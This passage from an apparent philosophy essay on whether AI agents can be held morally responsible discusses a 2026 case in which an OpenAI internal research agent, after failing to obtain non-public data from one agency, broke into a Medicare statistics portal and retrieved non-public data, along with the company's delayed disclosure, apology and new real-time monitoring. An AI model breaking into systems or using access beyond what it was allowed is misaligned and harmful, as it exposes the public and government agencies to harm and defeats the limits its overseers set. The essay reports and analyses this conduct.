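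| Shoemaker | That a machine provokes anger, though not that it merits anger |

On the criterion thesis, the most useful experiments vary what the agent knows or can do, as Stuart and Kneer did with knowledge. The effect of a robot's voice is a poor guide to the criteria, because few people would defend it if someone pointed it out to them. On Beglin's reading, this effect is a reason to criticise the practice. Defenders of the obtainment thesis can't distinguish reactions that reveal a standard from those that violate it, and they would have to accept that a change of voice could help to make a robot responsible.

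### The Medicare breach

Outside experiments, people still complain mainly to the company. In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

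Politicians described the agent as if it were a person. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer, if you like". His deputy said it had opted to "scale the fence". Somebody who climbed a fence after being told to keep out would show contempt for the people who had told him. But "if you like" suggests that Albanese was speaking figuratively, and he directed his complaint at OpenAI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says that Australia expressed its "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and that the company's delay had deeply disappointed Albanese.

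OpenAI also apologised. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October; Altman had declined to attend. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, in The Straits Times, reports that Kwon began by apologising, admitted that "We should have handled our responsibilities better", and called the company's response "not good enough".

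Kwon's testimony fits Strawson's categories rather well if we apply them to the company. He said the breach was accidental, which is an excuse, though perhaps only a partial one, since a company can be careless in how it tests its agents. He explained the delay by saying that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation", as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him, and had wanted to deal with technical people. He then said that this wasn't good enough. He never suggested that OpenAI was the sort of thing that cannot be expected to know better.

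He spoke of the agents quite differently, and both his words and the company's response are very close to the objective attitude. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said they "can be used in an accidental way", which no employer would say of a clerk who had broken into an office. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they aren't meant to. The company was also spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day searching its records for similar incidents, partly with other AI models.

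The Australian officials took the same attitude and treated the matter as a security fault. In emails and messages that the government released on 23 November, the cybersecurity staff discussed a "vulnerability", which they rated "low" in impact, and how to take the portal offline.

The government's plans also cover companies. On 10 November it accepted every recommendation of a review of the breach. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, companies will have to report misaligned behaviour by their systems, and a new regulator will be able to penalise the companies. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that officials will consider a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. It also reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be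 able to argue that they didn't know the computer was loaded. His remark compares the computer to a loaded gun, which people fear, though they resent whoever left it lying about. The name of the offence doesn't imply that the agent itself did wrong, since one can fail to prevent a flood as well as a crime.

If an OpenAI employee had got into the portal by hand, ministers would still have complained to Altman, but they would also have wanted to know who the employee was and what he thought he was doing. In the agent's case, they wanted to know how it got in and whether it could happen again. On the obtainment thesis, those questions are enough to show that the agent was not responsible. On the other readings, they show only that people presume agents to be outside the moral community. The presumption seems reasonable, but nobody tested it on this agent by finding out whether a refusal could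 mean more to it than an obstacle to getting an answer.

By 2056, a company in OpenAI's position might be able to plead that somebody else did it. In September 2026 a spokesperson said, "Our models took actions we did not intend." That is now a plea of accident, but it would become a claim that someone else was responsible if people regarded the models as members of the moral community. Stuart and Kneer predict that corporations will want to offload responsibility in this way. The plea need not succeed, because people can blame one party without blaming another any less. They can resent both a thief and the hospital that gave him the keys to the pharmacy, and Lima and colleagues discuss holding AI systems responsible alongside human beings. The agent also had no part in the four weeks between OpenAI recording the breach and emailing Australia, so the company would have to answer for those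 weeks whatever people thought of the agent.
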